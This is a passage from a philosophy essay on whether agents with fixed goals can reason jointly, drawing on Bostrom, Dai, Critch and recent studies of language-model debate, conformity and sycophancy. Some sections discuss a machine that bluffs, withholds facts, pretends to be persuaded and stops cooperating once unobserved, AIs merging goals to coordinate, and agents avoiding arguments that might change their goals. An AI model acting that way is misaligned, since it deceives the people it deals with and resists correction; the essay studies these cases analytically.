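People sometimes say that they could not abandon an end even if they tried. A pacifist, for example, may say that she could never take up arms. She is strong enough to lift a rifle, but she cannot bring herself to do it and does not want to be able to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of inability volitional necessity.

The pacifist resembles the machine with unchangeable words more than the one that counts oaks, because she still has to decide whether pacifism allows her to serve as a medic or pay taxes that fund an army. She also differs from any agent that preserves its goal for Bostrom's reason. Suppose a pill would make her willing to fight, and she knew that taking it would prevent two wars. An agent whose goal was to minimize war would take it, but many pacifists would refuse because their commitment concerns what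 they themselves do.

An agent that wants to preserve its goal has a reason to avoid any argument that might change it, however good the argument is. But a pacifist may read the best defence of just wars she can find because she wants to know whether she is right. Even if she says she can't give up her commitment, she may still think it could be mistaken.

Supporters of the preservation argument often treat human changes of heart as a sign of poor design. Totschnig reports their view that someone who leaves politics for her family never had a truly final goal, only a mixture of instincts and social influences. That is probably true of some people, but the explanation assumes that a well-designed agent would have a complete goal from the start. De Blanc's and Petersen's examples make this doubtful when the goal concerns something as complex as a life.

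### Which description fits present AI systems

Current AI systems do not closely match any of the four machines. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes the rational agent that always maximises its expected utility as a popular framing of AI. Recent evidence gives little reason to think this framing fits today's language models. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests them on 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, across 394 simulated environments. The researchers gave four widely used models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the same model showed strikingly different values in the two forms. This does not prove that the models have no stable goals, since people also say one thing and do another, but a single complete utility function should have produced more agreement.

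To respond to reasons as Ana does, a model would have to revise an aim because of something it had considered, and then apply the revised aim in new situations. Comparing a model's answers with its actions does not test for this. A model is probably best described as having a vague goal that it applies unevenly, though its makers can change the goal by further training.

Omohundro would expect such systems to become more consistent as they improve themselves. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all its fuel driving in circles, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Bostrom is more cautious about the related argument that agents with inconsistent beliefs will lose money to clever bookmakers. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, may lose little by leaving some inconsistencies alone.

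## What an agent with fixed goals could do in joint reasoning

Suppose an AI system did become fully consistent, with a complete utility function that nothing can alter, and Ana sent it to meet Ben in her place. The system assigns 10 to closing the forest, 7 to a walking reserve, 4 to splitting the forest and 0 to opening it with roads. Ben can still revise his ends. The system could do most of what Ana did when she and Ben reasoned together.

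### What the machine can and cannot do

The machine can share facts. If Ben wants roads only because he thinks nobody will walk, the machine gains by showing him that people do. Such exchanges can settle a lot of disagreements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* attributes much apparent moral disagreement to disagreement about facts, as when two people differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the machine will share a fact only when it expects its goal to benefit, so it would keep quiet about a survey showing that walkers don't disturb the owls. It could also trade what it knows for something that serves its goal. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act for both, and suggests that one might give up some control over it in exchange for the other's information.

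The machine can find inconsistencies in Ben's views. It could notice that "on foot" excludes people who use wheelchairs, although Ben says the forest should be open to anyone. It doesn't need to care about openness to notice this, just as a lawyer can find the gap in an argument for a cause she dislikes. Ben might then improve his end, so a machine that cannot reason about its own ends can help someone else reason about theirs.

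An agent with fixed goals can also propose finer-grained options. The two people who wanted the orange gained by telling each other which parts they valued, and the agent could do the same without having to think about what it values. It is also suited to bargaining, since Nash's model describes parties with fixed goals, but it may bluff. Critch points out that each party has a motive to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement, so that the other offers more.

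Whether the machine keeps an agreement depends on what its utility function covers. If it values only the forest, it will keep the agreement only as long as it needs Ben's trust or a court could enforce it. If it also highly values Ben having an equal say, it will leave his path alone even when nobody could stop it from digging up the path. So it can make a bare compromise, provided its designers gave it that value at the start.

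However, Ben cannot give the machine a reason to change what it seeks. The mossy sheepfold made Ana reconsider her definition of "wild", but describing it to the machine would not change the number the machine already assigns to a forest with a sheepfold in it. He can still change its forecast of what will happen, and so its choice.

Much useful discussion requires only this. The jurors who considered the road through the Daintree rainforest seem mostly to have worked out which policies suited concerns they already shared, and the machine could have done that as well as anyone.

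### Merging goals by agreement

Two such machines might nevertheless agree to replace their goals. Suppose Ben also sends a machine, which values opening at 10, the reserve at 7, splitting at 4 and closing at 0. In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AIs in this position to two companies. The AIs could trade, which requires them to bargain and then enforce the contract, or they could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. If they merge, they need to check only once, while building the third AI, that it will do as they agreed.

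Suppose the two machines could run the walking reserve under a contract, but each would lose 1 point by having to watch the other. The contract would then be worth 7 − 1 = 6 to each. A third machine that gave their goals equal weight would also choose the reserve, which scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7, while closing and opening each score 5. It would not need watching, so each original machine expects 7 by its old goal and agrees to merge. Dai adds that agents able to rewrite themselves could each adopt the combined function instead, if a trusted third party could verify the change. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people for reasons like these. Today's language models, however, have no explicit utility functions to average.

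Later that year, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two cases in which the plan fails. In one, an AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe made into paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent made into staples, and neither values a smaller share. A merged AI with equal weights would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but under a weighted sum a toss never scores higher than the better of its two outcomes. They could solve this by choosing weights that give the two goals equal scores, and having the merged AI toss a coin at the start and keep to the result. Critch's model allows this kind of random choice.

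In Dai's other case, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs each of them 2, and the contents are worth 3. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each values its own attempt at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and would go ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, value an attempt at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

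Critch worked out how a jointly owned machine should act when its owners have different beliefs. The owners want a policy that nobody could improve for one of them without making it worse for the other, where each judges the policy by their own beliefs. Critch proved that the machine must then choose, at every step, the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and o is everything the machine has observed. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first owner's beliefs, given what the machine had done, and E₁[U₁] is the utility the first owner would now expect from the action. The weights therefore shift towards the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

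In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. An even split is worth 20 to each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The formula produces this policy. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. With any fixed weights, the robot would do worse for at least one of them. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted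 sum.

The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The owners also choose the starting weights, and a policy that served only Alice would satisfy the theorem.

### A bargain that changes goals

A merger passes the tests for a deep compromise. The third machine would keep the reserve going even if Ben's side became weak or lost interest, because it now seeks a weighted mixture of wildness and openness.

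But those tests concern what happens after the change, and this change came about differently from Ana's. Her regard for Ben only helped her choose between versions of "wild", and she could explain why the version she chose was still wildness. The two machines learned nothing about wildness or openness. The weights would have been different if one machine had had a better fallback or had predicted the colour of a cake, and neither fact bears on which end is worth seeking. The new goal is not a more definite version of either old one. If the weights later shifted far enough towards openness, the third machine would build roads through the forest, which no version of "keep the forest wild" permits.

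A merger is therefore a bargain in which the parties compromise on goals instead of on land or money. An agent whose goal cannot change could still help build the third machine while keeping its own goal. An agent that rewrote itself would have a new goal, but its only reason for adopting that goal would come from the old one.

Critch suggests that a person might, without knowing it, act on a mixture of several outlooks, each combining beliefs about the world with a view of what is worth wanting. As the evidence favoured one outlook's beliefs, the person would give its values more weight, and this might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. If so, Ana's sense that she understands wildness better does not prove that she does. She can check by asking what changed her view. The straight rows of the spruce plantation are relevant to what wildness is, but Ben's being right about the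 weather is not.

### An open-minded person and an immovable one

Now suppose that Ana comes to the meeting herself and never moves, while Ben moves halfway towards her in every round. On a scale from 0 for a fully open forest to 10 for a closed one, Ben starts at 0 and Ana at 10. Ben moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and reaches 9.99 after ten rounds. An observer who measured only how closely they agreed would call the talks a success, even though only Ben had moved.

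Researchers who study how opinions spread have proved general versions of this result. In a model named after Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, study the case in which one participant never changes their opinion, and find conditions under which everyone else ends up agreeing with that participant. If several stubborn participants disagree, the group cannot reach consensus. In an example from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), a person between two of them ends up with an opinion exactly halfway between theirs. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves for a related model that everyone's final opinion is a mixture of the stubborn participants' starting opinions,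 so the other participants' starting opinions have no effect, however many of them there are.

Ben could protect himself by being a little stubborn. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out, each person has a stubbornness θ between 0 and 1:

new opinion = (1 − θ) × average of current opinions + θ × starting opinion

If Ben's θ is 0.2 and he weights his own current opinion and Ana's equally in the average, he settles at about 6.7 instead of 10.

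*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of language-model agents with adjustable stubbornness. With stubborn camps at both extremes, the pliable agents settled between them, close to where the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. When no agent was stubborn, the agents came to agree, but not always near their starting average of 0.50. Groups built on four different models settled at 0.50, 0.44, 0.15 and 0.01. Agents in the last two groups consistently misread one another's views in the same direction and believed their misreadings.

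Language models do not always average their views with those of other agents, either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight fairly small models changed their confidence in factual claims over 73,080 exchanges. The models sometimes moved away from the other agent's view, or beyond every view they had seen. In simulations based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

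Ben can stay just as open-minded without averaging his position with Ana's. If her story about the stream path gives him a good reason to move from 0 to 5, hearing it again gives him no reason to move to 7.5. Her persistence isn't evidence either, since she would say 10 whether the case for closing the forest was strong or weak. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that some language models kept their view of a moral dilemma when one of three other agents supported it, but changed it when all three opposed it. They argue that models should respond to the strength of reasons, not to who holds a view or how many do.

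Averaging also cannot produce a new idea. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that opinions that change only by averaging stay within their starting range. On Ana and Ben's scale, a walking reserve and a forest split in half might both count as 5, although they are very different forests.

Ben can learn from a partner whose goal is fixed, since her arguments may be good even if nothing could change her mind. But if she argues only for her side, he will have to find the other arguments elsewhere. And if her goal is mistaken, nothing he says will correct it.

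### Pretending to be persuaded

If Ben makes concessions only to people who also reconsider, the machine has a motive to say that it now sees wildness differently. He could test whether it is sincere by changing what it stands to gain. If it accepts an argument only when he is about to offer a concession, the argument did not persuade it.

Language models sometimes behave in a similar way. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models often argued against their own earlier answers when they were told of a judge whose outlook conflicted with those answers, but seldom did so without such a description. Their task was to persuade a judge, so they may have been doing what they thought the task required. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that models reported strong agreement with one another in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when instructed to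 be friendly, and in only 10 to 19 per cent when instructed to be hostile. Stated agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed position.

Ben could also ask the machine about a case they have not discussed, such as the disused quarry, and see whether its answer fits the end it says it has adopted. A capable machine could work out what a sincere convert would say, so actions that set back its original end are better evidence, particularly when it believes that nobody is watching. An expert might instead inspect its code. Dai thought this would be much harder with an existing AI than with a new one that both parties had watched being built. A machine that always acted on its pretended end would not harm Ben, but it has a reason to stop once it no longer needs his cooperation.

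### A goal that is fixed but vague

A machine whose goal was worded "keep the forest wild" could do more, even if it could not alter those words. If Ben mentioned the spruce plantation, the machine might give up "entered by nobody", and so revise its working idea of its end because of someone else's reasons. It could even reach a deep compromise about the narrow path, if its other judgements left open whether such a path spoils a forest's wildness.

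The wording of the machine's goal would still limit what Ben could persuade it of. He might convince it that a wild forest can contain a sheepfold, but not that wildness matters less than giving the town's children somewhere to play. The machine could not change its goal as Garver's student did when she gave up medicine for law.

Such a machine might also interpret "wild" to suit itself. It would have few other commitments to test an interpretation against, so it would need objections from someone like Ben more than Ana does.

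### Language models debating moral cases

Experiments with language models show how hard it is to tell whether a participant has revised an end. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which human commenters had disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or ask for more information. Their instructions were to change their verdicts if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement.

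In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. They changed their first verdicts in these percentages of the disputes:

| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on about 46 per cent of the disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in almost nine out of ten of these disagreements, while GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates overall. Gemini's position was much like Ben's when Ana would not change, although Gemini did not always adopt GPT-4.1's verdict.

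In the other format, the models took turns, and GPT-4.1 was no longer stubborn. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90 per cent of the disputes. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed on only about 40 per cent. GPT-4.1 tended to adopt a verdict it had just read, while Claude hardly ever did. The disputes were the same in both orders, so the strength of the reasons alone can't easily explain this difference.

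Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used another model to identify the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The values cited became 30 to 60 per cent more similar when models that had disagreed came to agree, but only 6 to 17 per cent more similar when they kept disagreeing. The cited values are closer to evidence about ends than the verdicts are, but a model that adopts another's verdict may simply repeat the reasons given for it. The researchers ran each experiment once and note that newer models may behave differently.

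A changed verdict may not be a response to the other debater. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On the questions where the copies disagreed, 37 per cent of answers changed when the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers. These questions had correct answers, so the rate for moral disputes may differ. But without a similar check, nobody can tell how many of Gemini's changes were due to GPT-4.1's reasons.

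Verdicts can also shift in a group whose members all start with the same values. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs and groups of three. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit more people, all six models judged the harm more acceptable in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the effect was clear only in groups of three.

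Models may even defend a position that they have no reason to hold. Wang and Koch falsely told eight models that they had previously given a particular answer to a dilemma. Three older models adopted that answer in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, and five newer ones in 12 to 42 per cent. The researchers then argued for the answer each model had originally given. In trials where a model had adopted the planted answer, seven of the eight models still preferred it 26 to 47 per cent of the time, and the eighth did so 86 per cent of the time.

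Even a sincere-looking change may last only as long as the conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and questions about safety. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. Their choices of action changed at different rates, 40.6 and 40.0 per cent respectively. The debate added text for the model to read but did not alter the model itself, so in a new conversation, without a record of the debate, it would start again from its old position.

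Qian's newer models changed their answers much less. In debates on 50 opinion questions, they ended with their initial answer in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. This may be partly because they mostly agreed with one another from the start, whereas Geng and colleagues chose subjects on which models often disagree and told each model to defend a side.

A model can also revise its view without changing its answer. One of Qian's questions was whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model named Inkling completely disagreed that it does, both before and after an exchange with GPT-5.6, but conceded during the exchange that it should not have called university a fundamental right. Counting only changed answers would miss this concession, although it is more like rethinking an end than many of the changes that would be counted.
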